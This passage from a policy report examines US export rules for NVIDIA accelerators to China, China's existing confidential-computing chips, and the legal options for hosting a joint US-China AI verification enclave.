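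NVIDIA made the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. It has weak computing power but fast memory, which suits it to running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a license to ship the H20 to China. The letter also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) or the speed of its connections. BIS did not change the published thresholds, so the H20 stayed outside 3A090 even though it now required a license. Exporters therefore cannot rely on the published thresholds alone to determine whether a chip needs a license.

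The strict restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025 NVIDIA said the government had promised to grant licenses, and the government issued the first ones in August. President Trump also proposed that NVIDIA and its American competitor AMD hand over 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The two sides had not completed that arrangement by November, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia’s downsized AI chip*.

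The same report covers the B30A, a scaled-down Blackwell chip that NVIDIA had designed for China. NVIDIA had already sent samples to some Chinese customers when the White House decided to block the chip's sale. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that the B30A would be more than twice as powerful as Huawei's best AI chip.

### The rule of January 2026

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for 25 percent of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on January 15, 2026.

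Exporters still need a license under the new rule, but BIS now weighs each application on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, BIS applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the applicant gave it strong reasons not to.

BIS seems to have set the first limit to include the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. The H200 is as fast as the H100 at computation and has a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it is well within both limits. The H100 qualifies too, because the policy also covers less advanced chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

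To have an application considered on its merits, the exporter has to certify a good deal:

- **Supply:** the sale will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert factory capacity from chips meant for such customers.
- **Volume:** the total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau will be no more than 50 percent of the total TPP of that product shipped to US customers.
- **Use:** the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
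- **Customer checks:** the buyer screens its own customers, describes its physical security and names any remote users from China and six other countries.
- **Testing:** an independent American laboratory, with no financial stake in the sale, will test each shipment in the United States before export.

The volume limit is cumulative. If NVIDIA had sold a million H200s to US customers since launch, it could send up to 500,000 to China, far more than any enclave discussed so far would use. Because exports to China cannot exceed half of US sales, the limit also excludes any chip made only for China. A Blackwell chip cut down to half the speed of a B200 would have a TPP of about 18,000 and could meet both performance limits, but NVIDIA could not export it under the new policy without first selling it in the United States.

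The testing condition requires the laboratory to confirm the chip's performance, specifically its TPP, memory bandwidth and capacity, and connection speed. The laboratory may examine a sample from each batch. BIS said in a press release that the tests verify "performance and security" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), but the regulation does not list confidential computing among the properties to be tested or require NVIDIA to disable it, so a licensed H200 could arrive in China with the feature intact.

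Two of the conditions could affect a verification agreement in ways BIS probably did not intend. The first bars Chinese cloud companies that buy licensed chips from transferring model weights trained on those chips to any user the exporter did not name in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop such a company from sending its model, even encrypted, to a neutral data center for inspection.

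US export rules also restrict transfers of chips that are already in China. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from other countries and for transfers within China. In export law, a transfer includes a change of user inside one country, so a Chinese company would apparently have to overcome that presumption to hand its licensed H200s to the operator of a neutral data center. The US government could grant permission in both cases, but a verification agreement would have to provide for it.

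The 25 percent payment is a separate tariff on chips imported into the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) says that the tariff applies to chips with the same performance thresholds as the export policy. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and chips shipped directly from there to China would not qualify for the new policy. NVIDIA therefore has to bring the chips to the United States for testing, and Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the government collects the 25 percent when they arrive.

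BIS approved nearly 900,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips under the policy between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data released by a US House committee and reported in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The approved chips have not necessarily arrived.

### Blackwell and later chips in December 2026

The B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per second, so it exceeds both limits of the January rule. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes Blackwell and its successor Rubin as barred from China. NVIDIA may still apply for a license, but BIS would begin from a presumption of denial. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that NVIDIA asked for permission to sell advanced Blackwell chips to China and the Trump administration never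 agreed.

The January limits are based on performance, not chip generation. A smaller Blackwell product such as the RTX PRO 6000 server card, with a TPP of about 8,000, could therefore qualify for review on its merits if NVIDIA met the other conditions, though BIS would not have to approve it.

The export status of this report's main chips in December 2026 is as follows. The TPP and bandwidth figures are derived from NVIDIA's published specifications.

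| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | How BIS treats an application to ship it to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Outside 3A090, but NVIDIA has needed a license since April 2025; the government has granted some |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | Presumption of denial, since NVIDIA made it for China and has no US sales to count toward the volume limit |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 3,350 | On its merits, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
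| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | On its merits, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

A US export license does not guarantee that a chip reaches China. NVIDIA said on November 17, 2026, that it had stopped shipping even licensed Hopper chips there, and Beijing has imposed its own import limits.

BIS had released the Remote Access Rule the day before NVIDIA's announcement, and the rule took effect on November 19. It mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power in other countries. It also requires licenses for chips sent to several more countries, including Singapore and Malaysia, and formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. It does not appear to have changed the treatment of chips shipped directly to China, since Reuters still described H200 licenses as case-by-case after its release.

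BIS sets these chip thresholds under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows it to change them without advance notice or public comment. Congress has not put them into a statute. BIS turned Trump's announcement about the H200 into a rule in 38 days, and it could withdraw that rule just as fast. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) mentions a proposed Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority over computing power rented from abroad, but the bill does not address chip thresholds.

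## Does China in fact have no confidential-computing accelerators?

China has confidential-computing accelerators, and Chinese companies already use them. Alibaba Cloud rents out servers in Beijing whose NVIDIA chips run in confidential mode and pass NVIDIA's attestation check. The chips are almost certainly H20s, which NVIDIA could sell in China without a license until April 2025. China may lack a large supply, the newest features, or a way to check the chips that does not depend on an American company.

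### What NVIDIA's documents list

NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the minimum firmware version for each Hopper model in confidential mode: 96.00.D9 for the H100 and H200, 96.00.D0.00.06 for the H20, and 96.00.5E.00.02 for the H800. These minimums apply to the original confidential mode, in which each confidential virtual machine gets one accelerator. A server with eight H20s could run eight such machines at once, but the accelerators could not work together on one model.

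For Protected PCIe, the eight-accelerator mode, the release notes list a single firmware version and do not mention the H20 or the H800. NVIDIA had announced the mode for servers with H100s and H200s.

The evidence that the H800 supports confidential computing comes mostly from documents. In *Does H800 support HCC?*, a February 2025 thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether the chip had this feature and was told that it did and that NVIDIA's usual setup guides applied. The user was also told that the H800 was the world's first accelerator with the feature. That was actually the H100, so part of the reply may be adapted marketing text. In another thread, *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, a user switched on confidential mode on an H800 and got driver errors. The card's firmware, 96.00.61.00.0B, had a higher version number than the 2025 minimum, so outdated firmware may not have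 been the cause.

NVIDIA's other lists vary. The first general release of the software, in 2024, targeted only the H100. A newer list for confidential computing under Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, includes the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000, but not the H20 or H800. The H20 and H800 still appear in NVIDIA's 2026 *Support Matrix* for its general business software. NVIDIA may therefore have stopped testing its newest confidential-computing software on these two chips, but leaving them off a list does not disable a feature that already works.

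### Confidential servers for rent in Beijing

The best evidence is Alibaba Cloud's *Build a heterogeneous confidential computing environment*, a setup guide updated in March 2026 that explains how to rent a server with one or eight confidential accelerators in the company's Beijing region. The host processors use Intel TDX. In the guide's sample output, each accelerator presents a valid certificate chain and a correctly signed report, and its firmware fingerprints match NVIDIA's reference values. The eight-accelerator server runs in Protected PCIe mode, and the four switches between its accelerators also pass the check.

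Alibaba does not name the chip, but its published specifications fit only the H20 among NVIDIA's usual Hopper models. Alibaba Cloud lists 96 gigabytes of memory per accelerator, 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second. The H100 and H800 normally have 80 gigabytes of memory, and the H200 has 141. NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a Hopper accelerator with an NVIDIA CPU, also comes with 96 gigabytes, but Alibaba's servers use Intel Xeon CPUs.

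If the chip is the H20, then eight H20s can work together in one confidential virtual machine, which was unclear from NVIDIA's release notes, and confidential computing worked on the H20 before those notes appeared. The sample output in Alibaba's guide shows firmware version 96.00.CF.00.05, just below the August 2025 minimum (the numbering is hexadecimal, so D0 follows CF), and a log in the guide dates from February 2025.

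Baidu offers a similar server. Baidu AI Cloud's *创建异构机密计算实例* ("Creating a heterogeneous confidential computing instance") shows eight accelerators and four switches passing the check in Protected PCIe mode. Baidu does not name the chip either, but it must be a Hopper model because NVIDIA supports Protected PCIe only on that generation.

| Chip | One accelerator per confidential virtual machine | Eight accelerators in one (Protected PCIe) |
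|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Supported by NVIDIA | Supported by NVIDIA |
| H20 | Supported by NVIDIA | Not named by NVIDIA, but almost certainly the chip in Alibaba Cloud's servers |
| H800 | Supported by NVIDIA, though one user reported errors | Not named by NVIDIA |

Alibaba markets the feature for ordinary business use. In another guide, Alibaba Cloud runs the Chinese language model DeepSeek-R1 on one of these servers and lets users check the server before they send it data. By May 2026 Alibaba Cloud had added instructions for running an AI agent the same way. These customers want protection from Alibaba, which operates the machine, much as each side in a joint test would want protection from whoever runs the enclave. The service shows that the feature works in China, but it doesn't show that the feature would withstand an attack by a government, because Alibaba has less reason to attack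 its customers than one state has to attack another.

### How many Hopper chips does China have?

NVIDIA does not publish shipments by model, so any estimate for the H20 and H800 has to start from revenue and an assumed price.

NVIDIA reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter ending in April 2025, during which the US began to require an export license. At $12,000 to $15,000 per chip, that is about 310,000 to 380,000 H20s. In the previous financial year, NVIDIA's revenue from China and Hong Kong was $17.1 billion, including gaming cards and other products. If all of that revenue came from H20s at $12,000 each, the total for both periods would be about 1.8 million chips. If half of it did, the total would be roughly 970,000 at $13,500 each. A reasonable range for H20 sales over both periods is therefore 300,000 to 1.8 million, with about a million as a central guess.

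The number of H800s is less certain. NVIDIA sold the chip in China for only part of 2023. Its revenue from China and Hong Kong was $10.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2024, including sales of gaming cards and the A800, an older accelerator with no confidential mode. If H800s sold for $30,000 each and made up a tenth to a half of that revenue, China received about 34,000 to 170,000 of them. Tencent Cloud's *Instance Specifications* listed H800 clusters in February 2026, so some are still in service.

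The H200 came later and met resistance from Beijing. By May 2026, a few months after the US relaxed its licensing policy, the Commerce Department had approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Lenovo. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports a limit of 75,000 chips, apparently per buyer, which would allow 750,000 in total. NVIDIA had not yet delivered any. The buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in American ones.

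Chinese companies did obtain some H200s later. In November, Financial Express (2026) relayed a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means three to seven, and all of these chips are on the mainland, China has about 30,000 to 70,000. Around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland.

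The figure of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, that would pay for at most 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. NVIDIA may have recorded some of the sales in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the report may overstate the number. In any case, an estimate of China's usable stock should leave these chips out until they cross the border.

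NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, confirmed on November 17, 2026, that shipments of licensed Hopper chips to China had stopped, but gave no reason. NVIDIA has left these shipments out of its sales forecast and has not said whether the halt is permanent.

### From owning a chip to using the feature

Many of these accelerators probably do not run in confidential mode today, and some of their servers could not support it without changes. Even with a suitable host CPU, the owner has to turn on its TEE in the server's basic settings. Owners should also match the accelerator's firmware, the operating system kernel and the driver to the versions in NVIDIA's release notes, according to a Lenovo Press guide (March 2026). An H20 in a server with an unsuitable CPU would have to be moved to another server before it could join an enclave.

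Firmware can be an obstacle even on a supported chip. According to a reply in *VBIOS update on H100 (Intel TDX + H100)*, an H100 with outdated firmware cannot enter confidential mode, and the owner has to get the update from the server's manufacturer. A large cloud company can easily do that, but the owner of smuggled or second-hand chips might have no manufacturer to ask.

A checker cannot fully verify a chip, even a genuine, working one with the correct firmware, unless NVIDIA has published the reference fingerprints for that firmware. In March 2025 a prospective buyer pointed out in *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* that NVIDIA's service lacked the fingerprints for one H200 firmware version. Alibaba's successful checks of the H20 suggest that NVIDIA has published fingerprints for at least one H20 firmware version.

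A commercial cloud setup would also need changes before two states could use it. An accelerator in confidential mode normally won't run work until the user or NVIDIA's software marks it as ready, which gives the user time to check it. Alibaba's startup script marks the accelerator as ready automatically. Alibaba also has customers install a build of NVIDIA's checking software from its server. Inspectors would want to bring their own copy and run the check before the accelerator receives any secret data.

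### Can the chips prove themselves from China?

An accelerator in Beijing can sign its report without connecting to NVIDIA. The report is an ordinary file, so American inspectors could send the chip a random number, receive the signed report and check it in the United States using NVIDIA's services. Chinese inspectors would want to check it themselves in China, and might not want to rely on a live connection to an American company.

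Both sides could save NVIDIA's certificates and reference fingerprints in advance and use them while they remain valid and the enclave's firmware and driver stay the same. The confirmation that NVIDIA has not revoked a certificate goes out of date much sooner. In a sample reply from September 2024 in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, the next update is due after one day.

Even when customers run the check on their own machines, the standard method, described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, gets the fingerprints and the revocation status from NVIDIA's online services. For isolated sites, NVIDIA offers a program called Trust Outpost that keeps copies of both on the customer's premises. NVIDIA recommends it in *Customer-Managed Attestation* for sites with strict rules on where data may go, but customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

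The two Chinese cloud companies use different methods. Baidu's guide uses the checking tool's remote mode, which normally sends the evidence to NVIDIA's service for verification. The guide's sample check succeeds. Baidu also runs its own server for the Intel certificates that customers need to check the CPU.

Alibaba's customers check the accelerator locally with a tool that gets the revocation status from a service Alibaba runs. With this service, the tool leaves out the random number it normally includes in its request for the status. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* explains that a matching number in the reply shows that the reply is not a copy of an earlier one. Without the number, Alibaba could keep presenting an old "good" reply after NVIDIA had revoked a certificate. If NVIDIA signs the replies and the tool enforces the expiry date, a reply valid for one day would hide the revocation for at most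 a day. The chip's report still contains a fresh random number, so Alibaba could not reuse an old report in the same way.

NVIDIA's license terms of September 2026 permit such copies, but cloud companies must state how often they update them and tell customers promptly about revocations. The companies also may not stop customers from using NVIDIA's own services, so an inspector who rented a server from Alibaba could bypass Alibaba's copy. Commercial use requires a paid license. NVIDIA may collect a customer's internet address and data that uniquely identify the accelerator, so regular online checks could show NVIDIA, an American company, which chips an enclave uses.

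The greater weakness is that NVIDIA controls the process. It could revoke the certificates of chips in China or stop publishing fingerprints for new H20 firmware. NVIDIA is subject to US law, so the US government might be able to order it to do either. China and the United States could agree to freeze the firmware and accept stored certificates, but they would then miss security fixes and might accept a chip whose key had leaked.

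### Which gaps matter for verification?

China already has enough hardware to query a finished model. One Alibaba server with eight accelerators has 768 gigabytes of accelerator memory. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each it would fit with 97 gigabytes to spare. A trillion-parameter model would need two of these servers, or one server with eight H200s. Several Chinese companies apparently each have enough H200s for more than a thousand such eight-H200 servers.

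Repeating part of a training run takes more chips, but only a small share of the likely stock. In the earlier example, repeating 0.1 percent of a large run within a month takes about 490 H100s or H200s, or 3,300 H20s. The 490 chips would be about 5 percent of the H200s that one of these companies reportedly obtained, and the 3,300 would be 1.1 percent of the H20s under the lowest estimate above. The H20s would also have enough memory, since six could hold one of the 32 blocks in that example.

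China would run short of these accelerators if it had to make its commitments through confidential computing in its own data centers. The original 100-day training run in the same example would take about 970,000 H20s, close to the central guess for China's entire stock. Network taps and power sensors would avoid this problem if researchers can make them work.

A small enclave could do without the better protection that Blackwell would bring. Red Hat (2026) lists three generations of confidential-computing accelerators, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin, and China has only Hopper in quantity. Blackwell's main advantage for an enclave is encrypted NVLink, which matters less in a neutral data center because the data center would have to guard its servers against physical attacks anyway. Alibaba is previewing servers with a 72-gigabyte Blackwell graphics card, but it advertises confidential computing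 only for its Hopper servers.

Future supply is a more lasting problem. The H20s and H800s will wear out, and models may outgrow them. If NVIDIA does not resume shipments, the largest reserve would be the H200s in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, they have more than twice the computing power of all the H20s in China, even under the highest estimate. The US has already approved H200 exports to the main Chinese buyers, so it is largely up to Beijing whether to let these chips in.

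## Could the United States license accelerators for verification alone?

BIS could already grant an ordinary export license for accelerators in a verification enclave in China, and a US government agency could probably ship its own chips there without one. The EAR include a standing permission for the equipment of nuclear and chemical inspectors, but not for chips brought in by an international AI inspectorate. BIS could add one by changing its regulations.

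A verification-only license would matter most if commercial sales ended. On November 20, 2026, President Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Licenses and temporary exports

To get an individual license, NVIDIA or a server manufacturer would apply to BIS and name the chips, the site and its operator. BIS already considers applications for H200s on their merits. For B200s, it would have to set aside its presumption of denial, and a signed agreement between the two governments would be a strong reason to do so.

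The license itself could contain most of the safeguards. Burga points out in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to set conditions for access to licenses. BIS could therefore require that the chips stay in one building, be used only for verification and be returned. It could also license the transfer of H200s that a Chinese company already owns.

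An individual license is less suitable for a long agreement because it normally expires after four years. It also permits a sale without requiring one. NVIDIA has stopped shipping even licensed Hopper chips to China, so the US government might have to buy the chips and send them itself. The Chinese government would also have to allow the imports.

Under the Validated End-User (VEU) program, BIS vets a foreign organization once and then lets it receive specified goods without a license for each shipment. The November 2026 rule abolished a special version for data centers but kept the general program, according to National Law Review (2026). VEU status is most useful to a factory with regular orders. An enclave would gain little from it because it needs only one delivery and a few spares.

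License Exception TMP, which permits temporary exports without a license on set terms, does not fit, even though the chips are supposed to come back. Under the US government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR, *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, 2026), only one paragraph of TMP is available for 3A090 chips going to China, and it covers goods sent abroad for inspection, testing, calibration or repair. In an enclave, the chips would be the inspection equipment, not the goods under inspection.

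### How nuclear and chemical inspectors get their equipment

License Exception GOV covers governments and certain international inspectorates. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) sets out its terms for nuclear and chemical inspections. These terms are the closest thing in the EAR to a model for AI verification.

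The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. American exporters may ship equipment without a license to its headquarters in Vienna or its offices in Toronto and Tokyo. The IAEA may then take the equipment to any country for official inspections, if it keeps control of the equipment and brings it back when the inspectors no longer need it.

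The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives goods at its headquarters in The Hague on similar terms, and must keep "effective control" of them. The paragraph on the OPCW also allows foreign inspectors to learn about controlled American technology from what they see and hear during inspections in the United States, as long as confidential business information is strictly protected. An AI agreement would need a similar term, because Chinese inspectors would visit American data centers full of controlled hardware.

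In both cases the inspectorate controls the equipment, and the inspected state does not get to use it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a seized accelerator could train the models that the agreement restricts, whereas a state would gain little by seizing a camera or a radiation detector.

The nuclear paragraph already restricts sensitive goods. The IAEA cannot use it for anything on the US government's Very Sensitive List or for the main controlled encryption products. It can use the paragraph for goods on the ordinary Sensitive List only when taking them to close US partners.

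Section 740.2 of the EAR restricts the use of License Exception GOV for AI chips. When 3A090 or 4A090 items are going to China, exporters may use only paragraph (b) of GOV, which concerns the US government. Paragraph (a) covers the IAEA and paragraph (d) covers the OPCW, so neither organization could use its own paragraph to bring an H200 into China. GOV has no paragraph that would cover a new AI inspectorate.

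### What a US agency could send

Paragraph (b) lets a US department or agency export goods for its own official use, or to carry out a program with foreign governments or international organizations. The program must be "authorized by law and subject to control by the President by other means". Under this wording, the Department of Energy could buy eight H200s, install them in a neutral data center in China and have its own inspectors run them. The paragraph also covers transfers within a country, so the department might be able to take over H200s already in China.

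Another part of the same paragraph lets a private company ship goods in support of a US program with a foreign government. It has four requirements:

- The agreement is in force, or the arrangement is in operation.
- The head of the responsible US agency, or a deputy chosen for the purpose, authorizes the shipment in writing.
- The company has a contract with a US agency to provide the goods.
- The US does not control the goods for reasons of chemical or biological weapons, which it does not in the case of 3A090 chips.

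The written authorization must list the goods, the end users and any restrictions. An agency head could therefore put most of the terms of a verification carve-out into a letter, without changing the EAR.

The main problem is who would own the chips. Paragraph (b) says that international organizations to which the US belongs do not count as US agencies, and it generally rules out shipments to them. The part on cooperative programs mentions agreements with international organizations, so it is unclear whether one could receive the chips. The legally safest arrangement would be for the US government to keep them, but China would then have to load its secret models onto machines whose owner is not neutral.

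Hiring a neutral operator would not easily solve this, because when an agency exports goods under License Exception GOV, its support contractors must work either in a facility that the US government owns or operates or under the direct supervision of a US government employee.

The size of an enclave could also rule out License Exception GOV. The November 2026 rule requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. According to National Law Review, no license exception applies to this requirement unless BIS provides otherwise. About 760 H200s would reach the limit. The 490 chips that could repeat 0.1 percent of a large training run in a month come to about 7.8 million TPP, but the 4,900 needed to repeat 1 percent would far exceed the limit. BIS would have to decide whether an enclave that tests a company's model gives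 that company access to computing power.

### Terms of a carve-out

AI verification could therefore proceed under existing rules if the US government keeps the chips or BIS grants a license. Giving an international inspectorate the same standing permission as the IAEA would require a new provision. BIS could add a paragraph to License Exception GOV for the inspectorate, but it would also have to amend section 740.2, which would otherwise prevent the new paragraph from applying to chips going to China.

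BIS could undo both changes as easily as it made them. Section 740.2 allows it to revise, suspend or revoke any license exception without notice, and even to order the return of a shipment already on its way. Congress could make the permission more durable by putting it into a statute. China might also ask for a promise in the agreement that the permission would last as long as the agreement did.

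Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, has drafted a rule that ties chip exports to security features. Under an exception for small orders, companies in less trusted countries could receive up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 and keeping the higher limit only for chips with certified protections against smuggling or misuse. The November 2026 rule abolished the exception he wanted to amend. Burga ruled out using such features to justify exports to China, because a determined state might circumvent them. His draft is therefore a precedent for how to write a carve-out, but he would probably object to one for China.

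The table illustrates one possible carve-out. This combination of terms is not a published proposal, and the last column shows which terms have a precedent.

| Term | Possible content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 500 H200s, listed by serial number | Illustrative |
| Owner | A joint or international body, which may not sell or lend the chips | Adapted from GOV's terms for the IAEA |
| Site | One named neutral data center | Harack and colleagues propose the neutral site; limiting the chips to one is illustrative |
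| Seals | Cameras and tamper sensors in the building; numbered seals on every server | Harack and colleagues propose the sensors; the server seals are illustrative |
| Inspection | Access for both sides, with inspectors from each always present | Harack and colleagues propose joint inspection; the permanent presence is illustrative |
| Software | Only programs whose fingerprints both sides have approved, always in confidential mode | Harack and colleagues propose jointly reviewed programs; the rest is illustrative |
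| Models | Chinese companies may send in models that they trained on licensed US chips | Illustrative; it removes an obstacle in the January 2026 rule |
| Repairs | One new chip for each failed one, which inspectors destroy | Illustrative |
| Exit | Return or witnessed destruction of all chips within 30 days | GOV requires the IAEA to return equipment; the deadline and witnesses are illustrative |

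The limit of 500 covers the 490 H200s in the earlier example and leaves ten spares. If the two sides only wanted to query finished models, eight chips and a few spares could be enough.

Inspectors would have to enforce the software rule, because the operator of an H200 can switch confidential mode off at the next reset. A future chip could enforce part of it. Burga lists "offline licensing" among the possible security features, under which a chip works fully only while it holds a valid, renewable permit. In an enclave, each permit could require signatures from both governments, so that the chips would stop working if either side withdrew. The double signature is another illustrative addition, and the H200 has no such mechanism. Burga expects some of these features to take years of research to make secure.

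BIS would also need technical help. Burga describes the agency as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and suggests that it rely on the Department of Defense and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to assess security features. The enclave's servers and seals would need a similar assessment.

### Could China divert or seize the chips?

The case against a carve-out is that the United States would lose control of the chips once they were in China. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that it is nearly impossible to verify who uses exported chips there, or for what. The owner could move them or give unauthorized users access without the exporter's knowledge. American exporters also cannot ensure that Chinese cloud companies screen their customers. IAPS considers it unfeasible to separate those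 customers from the Chinese military, which has issued dozens of tenders for tools built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

IAPS was assessing commercial sales of about 890,000 chips to buyers who would put them in their own data centers, where the United States has no resident inspectors. An enclave would be a single building with American inspectors inside. They could count the chips every day, check the seals and obtain a report from each chip, signed with its unique key. The report would show that the chip was still working, and the seals would show that it was still in its server. The inspectors would probably soon notice if a chip were stolen.

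Seizure is harder to prevent. If the agreement collapsed, China could expel the inspectors and keep the building and its accelerators, regardless of the exit clause. But the loss would be small. At an assumed $25,000 each, 500 H200s cost $12.5 million. They would add 0.7 to 1.7 percent to the 30,000 to 70,000 H200s that large Chinese internet companies may already have. If China ran all 500 for a year at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would perform about 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over 1 percent of the operations in the earlier example's large training run.

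IAPS's own figures support this. It calculates that DeepSeek would need 280,000 H200s to match Colossus 2, the largest data center of the American company xAI, as it stood in March 2026. The enclave would have less than 0.2 percent that many. China also could not hide the seizure, so the United States would know at once that inspections had ended.

If China seized a chip, its engineers could study it as well as compute with it. They could take as long as they liked to try to extract its private key, which would let them forge attestation reports until NVIDIA revoked the certificate. But China already has many Hopper chips to practice on, so its engineers would learn more from a seized Blackwell chip. That is a reason to equip the enclave with Hopper H200s even if Blackwell B200s would be faster.

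The objection becomes much stronger if China has to make its commitments through confidential computing in its own data centers. A carve-out would then have to cover well over 100,000 chips doing commercial work for their Chinese owners, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary sales. The argument that the chips would be few and that inspectors would be on site applies only to the enclave.

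Refusing an enclave for fear of diversion is also hard to reconcile with US policy. BIS has already approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese buyers without placing inspectors in their data centers. As long as it approves sales on that scale, 500 chips under guard should be acceptable. A refusal would be more consistent if Washington ended commercial sales altogether, but the computing power at risk would still be small.

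### Have the two governments discussed it?

Press accounts of the two leaders' meetings in September and November 2026 do not mention inspections of AI data centers, or chips for that purpose.

In September, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that month that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Trump was wary of going further. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was talking about AI cooperation in general, but joint verification would require this kind of opening.

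Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected that in November the two sides would compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge, and would continue work on the incident channel. The exchange on testing comes closest to verification, since the two countries would have to agree on tests before an enclave could run any. But they can compare methods without sharing hardware or showing each other a model. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

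Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A verification enclave would do little to help, because it can test models and records but cannot observe how commanders make decisions.

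American officials discussed chips after the meeting, but as a matter of US trade policy. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy under license and that Chinese companies have ordered few. An enclave of H200s would stay within that limit and fit Trump's preference for selling only older chips.

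A formal agreement still seems distant. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reported. An unwritten understanding would give a US agency little basis for using GOV, since the private-company route requires an agreement in force or an arrangement in operation. An individual license requires neither, so if the dialogue on testing led to a small pilot, BIS could license a single server with eight H200s for it before the two countries had agreed on anything larger.

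## Could the enclave be hosted outside China?

The United States and China could put the enclave in a third country, and a small enclave might not need a US license. No chips would enter China, so China could not seize them and would not have to approve their import. The enclave could use Blackwell accelerators, which the US does not let China buy. But since November 2026 US export rules have covered computing power that Chinese companies use abroad, and China limits what its companies may send out of the country. A site abroad would also depend on equipment and inspectors in China to show that the records it receives are complete.

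### The Remote Access Rule

For years, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could rent one in another country. According to WilmerHale, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that supplying computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Remote Access Rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

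The main provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume of computing power" to or for an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in China, Macau or another D:5 country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips concerned.

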